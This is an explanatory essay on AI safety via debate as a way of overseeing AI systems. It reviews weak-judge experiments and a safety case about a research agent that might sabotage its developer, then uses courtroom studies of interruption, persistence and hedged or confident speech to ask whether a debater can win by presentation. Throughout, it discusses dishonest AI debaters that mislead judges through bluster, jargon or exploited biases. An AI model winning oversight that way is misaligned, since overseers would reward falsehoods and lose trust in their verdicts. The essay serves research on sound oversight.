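# Can a dominant debater mislead a weak judge? Interruption, persistence and delivery in AI debate

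## How AI debate works and what it asks of the judge

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and developers can use the verdict as a reward when they train the systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, to address a weakness in the usual way of teaching models what people want. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones, but they also reward flaws that are too subtle for them to notice. The hope is that a second system, rewarded for finding such flaws, will point them out.

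### The rules and the central claim

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Copies of the same model can play both sides and improve against each other, much as Go programs do. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

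AI debate relies on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds, a debater's best strategy should be to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because any false statement would give its opponent an easy point. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who heard nothing more would choose it. The Alaska debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which seems to settle the question in Alaska's favour. But the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer and loses. The judge only has to weigh each point after a debater raises it,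 and doesn't need to think of the passport problem independently.

By design, the debate also left out nearly everything one could say about Alaska and Bali. A strong debater picks the line of argument most likely to win, so losing on that line is evidence that it would have lost on the others. For the same reason, a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, since Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

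Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means it stays practical as problems grow. Alone, H can settle a question q only if it can compute the answer. If one AI system supplies evidence x for H to check, H can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", the class NP. An opponent who may answer with any y changes the form to "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

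For example, suppose Alice gives a false total for the number of primes below some enormous number. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and if the total is false, either at least one of those counts is false or they don't add up to the total. Bob points to a half with a false count, Alice has to split it again, and this continues until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

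The proof works because the mathematician can choose H to suit the problem. H treats a subtotal the same way whether Alice asserts it once or nine times, and it cannot become impatient. Nothing guarantees that human judges behave this way, so the result leaves open whether presentation can sway them. The original proof was also limited because the honest debater might need an exponential number of computing steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

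### How experimenters set up a weak judge

A *weak judge* is a person or model that knows less, reasons less well or sees less evidence than the debaters. In 2018, few AI systems reasoned better than people, so Irving and colleagues suggested replacing the debaters' advantage in reasoning with an *information gap*, in which the debaters can read something the judge cannot.

*AI safety via debate* reports a small experiment in which the debaters could see more than the judge. Two search programs saw a handwritten digit, and a simple image classifier judged it from only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. After a six-pixel debate in which the liar had to name its false digit in advance, *judge accuracy*, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer,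 rose to 88.9%. It was 74.4% when the liar could change its story during the debate. The liar could exploit the judge's weaknesses even without a voice or a style. The classifier's ordinary mistakes were scattered across the digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, where this judge was easy to fool.

The experiment departed from the proposal by assigning each debater an answer to defend, as experiments usually do. In the proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. When sides are assigned, the *honest debater* has the correct answer and the *dishonest debater* has a wrong one, whatever either believes. This tests whether honesty is the winning strategy, which it is if the honest debater beats every dishonest debater that anyone can train. The test requires debaters who are good at defending wrong answers, and Irving and Askell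 warn that unpractised debaters might make honesty look stronger than it is.

Studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the format to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 and found that many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also compare debate with a judge who answers without help.

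### How good the judge has to be

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate demands a lot of human judges. A judge may cling to a false belief whatever the honest debater says, or may have to check an inference whose terms mean nothing to them. The rules also require judges to be unnaturally strict, since exposing one misleading argument is supposed to be enough to win, even if the opponent made several. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading. By the rules, Alice should win. Irving and colleagues note that a judge may be tempted to keep believing the powerful point, in which case explicit instruction would be important.

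They also suggested that above some level of judging ability, the debaters' own ability becomes the main limit. Irving and Askell developed this into what can be called the threshold conjecture, that debate would correct judges above some threshold of ability and make matters worse for judges below it. On their account, debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. If a judge gives up a bias once somebody exposes it, debaters who want the judge's vote have a reason to expose biases, and the judge ends up with better answers than they could have reached unaided. But a judge who likes hearing the bias confirmed teaches the debaters to confirm it.

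Irving and Askell write in a note to their paper that this threshold model "is only intuition" and could fail. The region between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not claim to know whether people are above or below the threshold.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates written by a strong language model about scientific and technical developments that few laypeople know. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. This is encouraging for human judges, but the final figure is less than eight points above chance, and the starting figure was below chance partly because the experimenters arranged for about half the judges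 to start from a false belief.

Tests with AI judges fit a single threshold of judge ability less neatly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With one pair of models in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did better when the two systems worked through their disagreement together, while the stronger judges did better with debate. The judge's ability relative to the debaters seems to matter, and so does whether the judge checks their claims.

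### Which errors a safety argument can tolerate

No judge is perfect, so anyone who relies on debate has to say how much error is acceptable. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Most of them were researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers train the agent by debate, and the argument then has to show that an agent that debates well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.

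One of the assumptions is "good human input", meaning that judges reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions they face. Buhl and colleagues divide judge error into two kinds. Random error should average out over training, because a judge who sometimes picks a winner by accident favours each side about equally often, and neither side learns anything from it. Systematic error, such as favouring claims that play on human biases or emotions, is dangerous because it rewards the same trick every time. The safety case therefore needs a bound on systematic error in human judgement. Because people cannot judge every training debate, a model imitates their judgement, and the safety case also needs a bound on the gap between the two.

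Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates as evidence for the bound on human error. In mathematics, experimenters can compare verdicts with known answers, but a good record there may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. They also leave open how low systematic error would have to be. They expect emotional and moral biases to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, but they expect faulty reasoning to remain. They list good human input among the hardest parts of the argument. Their sketch describes what would have to be shown, but they don't claim that anyone has shown it.

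### Presentational dominance, and three things it might change

A debater who wins through manner would cause this systematic error. *Presentational dominance* is an advantage that a speaker gains from how they present a case rather than from its evidence or reasoning. In speech, it can come from interrupting, persisting until the other side gives way, or sounding sure. Repetition alone does not prove it, because a debater who returns to a point that the opponent keeps dodging is giving the judge useful information. The test is whether the advantage survives when only the presentation changes.

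Most AI debate is written, so debaters who take turns cannot talk over each other and the judge hears no tone of voice. Irving and Askell recommended transcripts because human liars give themselves away by their voice, eyes or hesitations. If an honest debater won because of such tells, the win would not show how an AI liar might fare.

A debater can also dominate in writing, by repeating a claim until it seems established, writing so much that a reply covers only part of it, or changing the question to one it can answer. Human debaters used similar evasion in OpenAI's 2019 debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that debaters can use technical jargon, which readers may mistake for expertise even when it adds no substance. Rules can limit some of these tactics. For example, Carro and colleagues told their debaters to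 stay within 100 words a turn.

Studies of dominance measure different outcomes that are easily confused. *Perceived control* is how much control observers think a speaker has over the exchange. *Credibility* is how believable, competent or trustworthy they find the speaker. Both are ratings of a person or system, whereas *judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdicts match the truth.

Either rating can change without changing accuracy. An observer may notice that a speaker has taken over a conversation and trust them less for it. A judge may find a debater somewhat more credible, go from 80% sure of the other side to 65%, and still vote the same way.

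Even when a technique changes votes, its effect on accuracy depends on which side uses it. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 70 of 100 plain debates, and bluster moves ten verdicts towards whichever side uses it. The judge then gets 60 right if only the dishonest debater blusters, and 80 if only the honest one does. An experimenter who gave the technique to each side equally often would find an average of 70, as if bluster had no effect. This is why Liu and colleagues applied each technique to the correct side in some debates and to the wrong side in others.

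Bluster would still be a concern in training even if it left average accuracy unchanged. The dishonest debater in this example wins 40 debates in 100 with bluster and 30 without, so training will teach it to bluster. The honest debater has the same incentive. If both learn to bluster, the two effects might cancel, or they might obscure the evidence and lower accuracy overall, and we can't tell which from these win rates alone.

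A judge's accuracy can also fall when neither debater dominates. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never corrected the mistake because he or she did not know what the judge was thinking. Irving and Askell could call the verdict wrong only because they knew the answer, and their first requirement for a debate experiment is that the experimenters know it. If a mock trial's script doesn't establish who is guilty, researchers can measure whether interrupting makes a lawyer seem more in command or more believable, but not whether the jurors were misled.

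## The Duke cross-examination experiment: interrupting and refusing to yield

In the summer of 1974, a Duke University research team tape-recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina. The team used the recordings, more than 150 hours of testimony and other courtroom speech, to design experiments on whether the way a speaker presents evidence changes how people respond to it. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) reports the results. In one experiment, students judged a lawyer and a witness who kept talking over each other.

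### From recorded trials to staged testimony

Books on trial tactics had long told lawyers how they and their witnesses should speak, but the advice came mostly from the writers' experience and intuition. Conley (a lawyer training as an anthropologist), O'Barr (an anthropologist) and Lind (a social psychologist) wanted to test such advice. They asked lawyers which speaking styles mattered. Many were sure that style made a difference but could seldom say precisely which styles they meant.

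The recordings were more useful. The team made them with the court's permission, using the same equipment as the court reporter, which didn't appear to disturb the proceedings. Observers trained in both law and anthropological fieldwork took notes at each trial so the team could match the tapes to the cases. The team then chose four patterns of speech to study. Three were ways of giving testimony, such as hedging every answer. The fourth was the verbal clash between lawyer and witness, which they heard most often in cross-examination, when a lawyer questions the other side's witness. The two would interrupt each other until both were talking at once. This is called *simultaneous speech*, and it lasts until one of them gives way.

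Recordings alone can't show how a clash affects a listener's opinion, because a lawyer who fights for the floor in one trial may also have a weaker case than a lawyer who waits his turn in another. The team therefore hired actors to perform a passage of real testimony in several versions, with the same facts in each, and asked listeners to rate the speakers. In the project's first experiment, 96 students each heard one of four tapes, chosen at random. Random assignment leaves no systematic difference between the groups, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the manner of speaking must be the cause.

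This is the right kind of test for presentational dominance because only the presentation changes. Conley and colleagues accepted that this control had a drawback, since people may not react to a tape in a laboratory as they would to a trial.

### Four versions of one cross-examination

For the interruption experiment, the team used a trial in which a woman accused her alcoholic father of assaulting her mother. When the defence lawyer cross-examined her, they rarely let each other finish a question or an answer. Two male actors re-created the exchange in four versions, and undergraduates listened to the recordings.

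All four versions of the cross-examination contained the same evidence. In the control version, each man waited until the other had finished. In the other three, both men interrupted often, but the versions differed in who kept talking. The lawyer outlasted the witness in most clashes in one version, the witness outlasted the lawyer in most clashes in another, and each prevailed about equally often in the third.

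The students then rated the lawyer on several scales, where +5 was the most favourable answer and −5 the least. These were the averages:

| Rating of the lawyer | No overlap | Lawyer dominates | Witness dominates | Neither dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the testimony | 2.90 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 2.30 |
| Fairness to the witness | 1.40 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Intelligence | 2.30 | 1.68 | 2.79 | 2.35 |

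The students also rated how much opportunity the witness had to present his evidence. The average rating was 1.50 when the witness dominated and 1.60 when neither man did, and it was significantly lower when the lawyer dominated. The same evidence came out every time, so the students seem to have been judging the struggle for control rather than how much evidence the witness presented.

Overlap lowered the lawyer's *perceived control*, whoever won the clashes. Conley and colleagues put the probability of getting such a difference by chance at less than 3 in 100. The rating was lowest when the lawyer kept winning, but this may not mean much, because they don't report a significant difference in control between the version where he won and the one where the witness won. It is safer to conclude that winning the clashes did not restore the control he appeared to lose by taking part in them. Even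 his lowest average was above zero, so the students still thought he had some control.

The lawyer also seemed significantly less fair (by 1.59 points) and less intelligent (by 1.11 points) when he dominated the clashes than when the witness did. The lower fairness rating makes sense, since talking over somebody is arguably unfair.

It's harder to explain why the lawyer also seemed less intelligent. *Turn-taking and interruption in political interviews* (Beattie, 1982), which compares television interviews with Margaret Thatcher and James Callaghan, offers one possible explanation. It cites evidence that observers tend to explain people's behavior by their personalities and overlook their situation. Students who heard the lawyer struggle with a stubborn witness may therefore have attributed the struggle to the lawyer. Their inference may have some basis, because Beattie also describes a 1977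 experiment in which the less intelligent members of three-person discussion groups interrupted more. But that experiment never defined an interruption, and even if the lawyer was unintelligent, that wouldn't show that the client was untruthful.

The lawyer scored highest on fairness and intelligence when he interrupted and then gave way. He averaged 2.00 for fairness and 2.79 for intelligence, compared with 1.40 and 2.30 when he never interrupted. Conley and colleagues don't say whether these gaps are statistically significant. If they are real, refusing to yield hurt his scores more than interrupting did.

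Conley and colleagues advised lawyers to avoid overlapping speech and not to try to dominate when it happens. The ratings support this advice as far as a lawyer's image is concerned. They are evidence against the simple fear that a speaker will impress the audience by seizing the floor.

### Impressions without a verdict

For this experiment, Conley and colleagues report only ratings of the listeners' impressions, with no verdict and no estimate of how likely it was that the father had committed the assault. The students could have thought the lawyer a bully and still come to doubt the witness, or disliked his manner and ignored it when they thought about the case.

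*The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (The Jury Expert, 2011) lists studies in which a lawyer's speech patterns, gender or race influenced the verdict. But jury researchers generally agree that the evidence matters far more, so ratings of fairness and intelligence are a weak guide to how many votes the Duke lawyer would have lost.

Even if listeners had given a verdict, it would not have shown whether the lawyer's manner misled them, because the experiment never established whether the accusation was true. If the woman had invented the assault, a lawyer who made listeners doubt her would have brought them closer to the truth.

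The design also excluded what may be the most harmful effect of interruption. In a real argument, people interrupt partly to stop others from making their points. The Duke team had to keep the evidence the same in all four versions to isolate the effect of manner, so the lawyer's interruptions never kept any of the witness's evidence from being heard. In a debate used for oversight, an interruption could keep the honest debater's refutation from reaching the judge, and the method depends on the judge hearing it. Interruption could also make the refutation itself worse. Beattie points out that people find it very difficult to talk and listen at once, especially when the speech is complex, so debaters who talk over each other may miss the claim they need to answer. A speaker might therefore gain overall from interrupting despite losing some of the judge's respect, but the Duke ratings measure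 only the loss of respect.

The experimenters varied who gave way, but both men interrupted in every version with overlap. The experiment therefore shows how listeners respond to a mutual struggle and to its winner, rather than to interruption by only one of them. Conley and colleagues also don't say how many students took part or how widely the ratings varied around each average, so it's hard to judge how precise the figures are.

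The lawyer and the witness also had unequal roles, since a lawyer asks the questions and a witness has to answer them. *Control and resistance* (Levit, 2024) describes the strategic use of questions to control testimony as essential to a successful criminal trial, and notes that witnesses can resist. When a lawyer has to talk over a witness, jurors may conclude that he can no longer control the testimony by asking questions. This would explain why overlap reduced the lawyer's perceived control even when he won, because the struggle showed the limits of the authority he started with.

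Jurors may also hold lawyers to a higher standard of fairness. Conley and colleagues mention that jurors often hear a lawyer described as an "officer of the court", and that lawyers move freely around the courtroom and manage the flow of information. Two debaters with the same role would have no such authority, so a judge who found one of them rude for interrupting wouldn't necessarily think that debater had lost control of the other.

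### Does a witness gain by holding the floor?

Conley and colleagues also wrote that witnesses should "resist efforts by opposing counsel to cut short their remarks", one of several habits they said would enhance a witness's *credibility*. This is the closest they come in the article to claiming that persistence helps. If they were right, refusing to yield might make a debater more believable, whether or not the debater was telling the truth.

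None of the ratings the team reports for the interruption experiment supports the advice. They headed the results table as a rating of witnesses, but it doesn't include how believable, competent or trustworthy the witness seemed. Three of its four rows describe the lawyer, and the other describes the witness's opportunity to present evidence. A witness can have plenty of opportunity and still fail to convince. The students also answered questions that the article doesn't report, so the team may have had better support for the advice than they published there. O'Barr and Lind (1981) returned to the experiment in *Ethnography and Experimentation* and concluded that a lawyer seems to lose some control whenever he gets into a verbal conflict with a witness. That claim is narrower than the advice and doesn't address the witness's credibility.

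The published ratings could support the opposite advice. The lawyer seemed fairer and more intelligent when the witness held the floor than when the lawyer did. A witness who wants jurors to think badly of the opposing lawyer might therefore do better to stop talking and let the lawyer be overbearing. This is also speculation, because jurors who think less of the lawyer don't necessarily think more of the witness.

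The advice to stand up to a lawyer may have come from the project's other experiments, in which witnesses who spoke without hedging or hesitation seemed more credible. But speaking firmly in your own turn is different from continuing to speak in someone else's, and the lawyer's ratings suggest that listeners sometimes reward the first and punish the second.

An appendix to O'Barr's book *Linguistic Evidence* contains transcripts of the overlapping and non-overlapping speech that the students heard.

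### When only one speaker interrupts

The Duke experiment had no version in which only one speaker interrupted, but a later experiment by the psychologist Marianne LaFrance did. *Gender and Interruptions* (LaFrance, 1992) played 151 students a scripted 45-second conversation between two acquaintances who meet on campus and talk about assignments and holiday plans. Only one of them interrupted, twice, and changed the subject each time. The two speakers were more like debaters than a lawyer and a witness are, because neither had formal authority over the other, but they weren't arguing about anything.

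The students rated both speakers on eleven seven-point scales, which LaFrance combined into three measures. Interrupters scored 4.84 for confrontation and the people they interrupted scored 2.64. The gap was smaller for disrespect, at 5.63 against 5.02, and for assertiveness, at 4.83 against 4.44. The interrupter seemed stronger and more dominant, but also ruder, less rational and more self-centred. The students found the interrupted speaker more irritable, though LaFrance suggests they may have meant "irritated", which would fit someone who keeps being interrupted.

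Sara Farley reported a similar mixture in 2008. According to *Two experiments found that people who interrupted others during a conversation*, an article on the parenting website Artful Parent, observers credited interrupters with more status and influence but liked them significantly less, especially when the interrupters were women. In one of the experiments, the observers listened to a scripted conversation with five interruptions. This popular retelling deserves less weight than LaFrance's own figures, but in both accounts an interrupter can gain status and lose goodwill at the same time.

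The Duke result, in which interruptions made the lawyer seem less in control, may differ from this one because the comparisons were different. LaFrance's students compared an interrupter with the person interrupted, while the Duke students' ratings allow a comparison between the same lawyer with and without overlap. It may also matter that the person interrupted in LaFrance's recordings did not resist, so the interrupter visibly took over, whereas the Duke witness fought back in every version with overlap. LaFrance recommended that future experiments include conversations without interruptions and conversations in which both people interrupt. The Duke team had used both in 1978, but nobody seems to have put all these conditions into one experiment with speakers of equal standing.

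If interrupters gain status but lose goodwill, the effect on a verdict depends on which matters more to the judge. Interrupting might sway a judge who defers to apparent authority but put off one who distrusts rude people. LaFrance didn't ask her students to choose between two positions, so we can't learn from her ratings which reaction is more common.

Her results also show that people can judge the same words more harshly depending on who speaks them. On average, the students rated women who interrupted no differently from men who interrupted. But a woman who interrupted a man scored 6.72 for rudeness, compared with 6.42 for a man who interrupted a woman and just under 6 for interrupters in same-sex pairs. LaFrance attributes this difference to power. In her account, people accept interruptions from those of higher status but take them as insults from those of lower status, and observers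 tend to assume that a man has higher status than a woman. She argues that if the students had expected better manners from women, they would have rated female interrupters more harshly whether they interrupted a man or a woman. The evidence for her account is incomplete, because the two kinds of mixed-sex pair did not differ significantly on the combined measure of disrespect.

One reason for caution about the Duke tapes is that the original witness was a woman facing a defence lawyer, and the team replaced her with a man. Listeners might have reacted differently to a lawyer who talked over a woman describing an assault in her own family, or to a woman who refused to let him.

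### What counts as an interruption

In the studies so far, the experimenters decided what counted as an interruption, but Katherine Hilton, a linguist at Stanford, asked listeners. Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines how people perceive interruptions in conversation* describes how she played scripted audio clips to 5,000 speakers of American English and asked whether the people in them seemed friendly, seemed to be listening, or were trying to interrupt. The answers depended partly on how the listeners liked to talk. "High intensity" speakers, who are uncomfortable with silence, heard overlapping talk between people who agreed with each other as friendly and engaged, and preferred it to conversation with pauses. "Low intensity" speakers heard overlap as rude whatever the people were saying. Hilton considers these the ends of a spectrum, with most people in between.

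A split like this probably doesn't explain much of the Duke result, although it can disappear in an average if half the listeners admire a speaker for joining in and the other half resent it. Hilton's groups disagreed about overlap between people who shared a view and kept to the subject. Almost everyone agreed about the clips in which the interrupter changed the subject or raised their voice, and a hostile cross-examination is more like those.

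Beattie's review of earlier research is consistent with Hilton's results. By the 1970s, several psychologists had found that interruption, traditionally taken as a sign of dominance, could have other causes. One group found that people with a strong need for approval interrupt more, and suggested that some interruptions express shared enthusiasm. Another researcher found no significant relationship between how often people interrupted overall and how dominant they were. Counting interruptions would therefore be a poor way to measure whether one side was dominating a debate. An experimenter would also need to know whether the interruptions made the other speaker lose a point.

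Hilton's listeners also disagreed about women who interrupt. When the clips contained obvious interruptions, men tended to rate a female interrupter as ruder, less friendly and less intelligent than a male one who followed the same script. Women showed no significant bias. LaFrance had found that male and female students differed little in how they judged interrupters of either sex, so the experiments conflict on which listeners are prejudiced. In both, though, some listeners marked down a speaker for who she was, which would be a systematic error if it affected a judge's verdicts.

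In a few of these experiments, listeners also made factual mistakes. In one of LaFrance's pilot studies, only 40% of listeners correctly reported how often each speaker had interrupted when both speakers were of the same sex. The figure rose to 80% when she added photographs to help listeners tell the speakers apart. Mennella and Orcutt (1995), in *Gender and Perceptions of Interruption as Intrusive Talk*, asked students how much each person had talked in a recorded conversation between a man and a woman. When the woman interrupted the man in an otherwise cooperative conversation, both male and female students significantly overestimated how much she had said. Interruption therefore made listeners less accurate on a question with a known answer, but that question was about how much each person had talked, and the students did not have to decide who was right.

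## The Duke speech-style experiments: confident delivery and warnings to jurors

The Duke team's other experiments studied how witnesses sound when nobody interrupts them. This is closer to written AI debate, where a debater can still sound confident. In the Durham recordings, some witnesses answered plainly and others hedged their answers. The team tested whether listeners believed the plain speakers more.

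### One answer in two styles

Conley and colleagues called the qualified style "powerless" speech. It contains many hedges ("I think", "kinda"), hesitations ("uh", "well"), polite forms such as "sir", and statements that end with a rising intonation, like questions. It also contains many intensifiers, such as "very" and "definitely". These normally strengthen a claim, but if a speaker uses them all the time, listeners may stop taking the speaker seriously when they are missing. "Powerful" speech has few of these features, but it need not be loud or aggressive.

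In one of their examples, a lawyer asks how long a witness stayed before an ambulance came. The powerless answer begins "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes", and the powerful one begins "Twenty minutes." The styles are named for the social standing of the people who tended to use them. Poor and uneducated witnesses used the powerless style most, and women used it more often than men. Well-educated professional men and expert witnesses of both sexes used it least.

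The 96 students heard testimony about a collision between a car and an ambulance. The patient in the ambulance, who was already critically ill, died soon afterwards, and the family sued. The witness was a friend who had been riding with the patient. A man and a woman each recorded the same facts in both styles. The woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges and 73 hesitations, compared with 2 and 13 on her powerful tape, and ran two minutes longer. The man's powerless tape was somewhat milder, because the team thought a man would sound abnormal if he copied the original female witness faithfully.

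The students rated the witness from −5 to +5:

| Average rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Powerful speech did better in every comparison, and the differences were large, at between 1.35 and 2.80 points. All were statistically significant except the difference in how convincing the woman was, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. But the students still tended to believe the witnesses who used powerless speech, rating their truthfulness well above zero. Nobody contradicted the witness on the tape, so the experiment doesn't show whether a powerful speaker would have been believed over a powerless one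 who said the opposite.

The team had turned a manslaughter case into a civil suit partly to ask how much money the family should receive. But the article reports no awards, so here too we have impressions of a speaker but no decision on the case.

### Is a hedge only a matter of style?

These ratings are evidence of presentational dominance only if the hedges gave the students no information about the accident, and they may have given some. "It seems like it was about twenty minutes" is a weaker claim than "twenty minutes", and a listener should rely on it less if the speaker means the hedges.

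Conley and colleagues accepted that style could sometimes help a jury find the truth, but they worried that many people hedge out of habit. One of their sample witnesses, asked how long she had lived in the town, answers "All my life, really", though she is presumably in no doubt about it. A juror who hears someone for ten minutes has little chance of telling habit from uncertainty. If poor witnesses hedge out of habit more often than others, jurors who mistake the habit for uncertainty will believe them less than they should.

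A later experiment mixed style and substance more obviously. Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002), in *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition*, gave 115 students a written speech in favour of higher parking fees at a university. To make the speech powerless, they added hedges, hesitations and questions such as "isn't it?". But when the speech had strong arguments, they also changed a professor's finding from "in virtually every case" to "in some cases", and "would" to "might". Readers could therefore have found the powerless version less persuasive because it claimed less.

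The same problem would arise in testing AI debaters. An honest debater that hedges because the evidence is uncertain gives the judge useful information. The judge errs only by treating the hedge as a sign that the other side is right, or by trusting an opponent that leaves out hedges the evidence requires.

### Long answers and grand words

Trial manuals advised lawyers to let their own witnesses tell the story at length. The Duke team tested this advice with 82 undergraduates and 43 law students, using the testimony of a convenience-store clerk who was the victim of an armed robbery (Lind, Conley and colleagues, 1978, *Social Attributions and Conversation Style in Trial Testimony*). In the "narrative" version, the clerk gave long answers to a few questions. In the "fragmented" version, the lawyer drew out the same evidence with many short questions.

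Narrative answers helped only some witnesses with some listeners. Undergraduates rated the male witness's competence at 1.58 when he gave long answers and −0.29 when he gave short ones. Law students rated the female witness at 2.40 with long answers and 0.18 with short ones. Answer length made no substantial difference to how law students rated the man or how undergraduates rated the woman, though undergraduates rated her slightly higher when her answers were short. Legal training changed which witness benefited, but law students were no less susceptible to style than undergraduates.

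Conley and colleagues suspected that listeners were inferring the lawyer's opinion of the witness. A lawyer who lets a witness talk seems to trust them, while one who prompts them for every detail seems not to. The ratings fit this account. When the woman gave long answers, the law students put the lawyer's opinion of her competence at 3.40, compared with 0.82 when her answers were short. So long answers helped because listeners took them as a sign of the lawyer's trust, which they could do only because a lawyer controlled the questions. An AI debater has no such lawyer, so writing at length can't help it in this way.

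Length could still matter in writing for other reasons. Kendro (2026), in *Lexical Diversity Predicts Juror Perceptions of Written Eyewitness Statements*, asked 64 mock jurors to rate written statements. The number of words and the variety of the vocabulary predicted how accurate, credible and deceptive a statement seemed. Different people had written the statements, so the jurors may have noticed other differences that accompanied these features. The features may also be real clues to truthfulness, since Kendro describes a 2013 experiment in which truthful statements tended to contain more words, and more different words, than false ones. Yet experienced raters with a background in security recognised only 52% of the truthful statements and 41.7% of the false ones, so they evidently made poor use of whatever clues the wording contained.

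The third Duke experiment on testimony concerned "hypercorrect" speech, in which a witness tries to sound more formal than usual and makes mistakes. The team first noticed it in an assistant ambulance attendant with minimal first-aid training. He said "seventy-two hours" instead of three days, said he was "not cognizant" of things he had forgotten, and described a woman who had only been knocked out as "comatose". Students heard an actor give testimony either this way or in ordinary formal speech. They rated the hypercorrect witness less convincing (2.05, against 3.19 for the formal witness) and less competent (−0.09 against 2.19). The largest difference was in how qualified he seemed to discuss the patient's health (−3.24 against −0.62).

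Conley and colleagues concluded that jurors form expectations from a witness's apparent background and mark him down for speaking more grandly than they expect. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that somebody who confuses unconsciousness with a coma is probably a poor guide to a patient's health, so the students had some reason to rate him lower. Either way, grand language failed because the listeners saw through it. We shouldn't expect the same protection against a strong language model, which can use technical terms correctly in support of a bad argument.

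### Warning the jury

Courts often deal with unreliable information by telling jurors how to treat it, and developers could give debate judges similar instructions. The Duke team tested this approach by repeating the powerful and powerless experiment with three instructions, each given to students before they heard the tape. The standard instruction said that jurors could consider a witness's "manner and appearance". The general warning added that studies had found that how people speak may affect whether they are believed, and that speaking styles often reflect background. The specific warning also gave examples, such as starting sentences with "It seems to me" or ending them with a rising intonation. It said such a witness might be cautious by habit, might not know what happened, or might be evasive.

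Neither warning significantly reduced the effect of style. Subtracting the average rating of the powerless witness from that of the powerful one gives these gaps:

| Gap between powerful and powerless | Standard | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman: telling the truth | 2.26 | 1.66 | 2.14 |
| Woman: convincing | 2.52 | 2.00 | 2.96 |
| Man: telling the truth | 0.94 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
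| Man: convincing | 2.21 | 1.89 | 2.57 |

For the male witness, the gap was widest after the specific warning on all five of the team's scales. This may be chance, or a list of powerless features may have taught the students what to notice. For the female witness, the gap was narrowest after the general warning on all five scales, so the team may have missed a small benefit. The article doesn't report how many students took part in this follow-up, so it's hard to know how small a benefit the team could have detected.

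Conley and colleagues weren't surprised, because jurors seldom obey instructions to disregard information that seems useful. But they never told jurors to disregard style. They let jurors decide what a hedge meant, and in the specific warning they suggested that it might be a sign of evasion. A firmer instruction might have worked better, or it might have made jurors ignore honest expressions of doubt.

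Being aware of a technique may also be a weak defence against it. Van Zant and Berger (2019) studied people who changed their voices in order to persuade, mostly by speaking louder and varying their volume. Listeners could detect the attempt, but it still persuaded them because the speakers seemed more confident without seeming less sincere. Judges who notice manipulation in an AI debate could still be swayed by it.

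Information can help when it gives listeners an innocent explanation for how a witness speaks. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer* (2025), mock jurors rated witnesses who stammer as less confident than other witnesses but more likeable and trustworthy. Telling jurors about stammering raised the likeability and trustworthiness ratings further but did not change how confident the witnesses seemed. Jurors could presumably accept that a stammer had nothing to do with the evidence. A hedge is harder to explain away, because jurors can't learn from a general instruction whether a particular witness is unsure.

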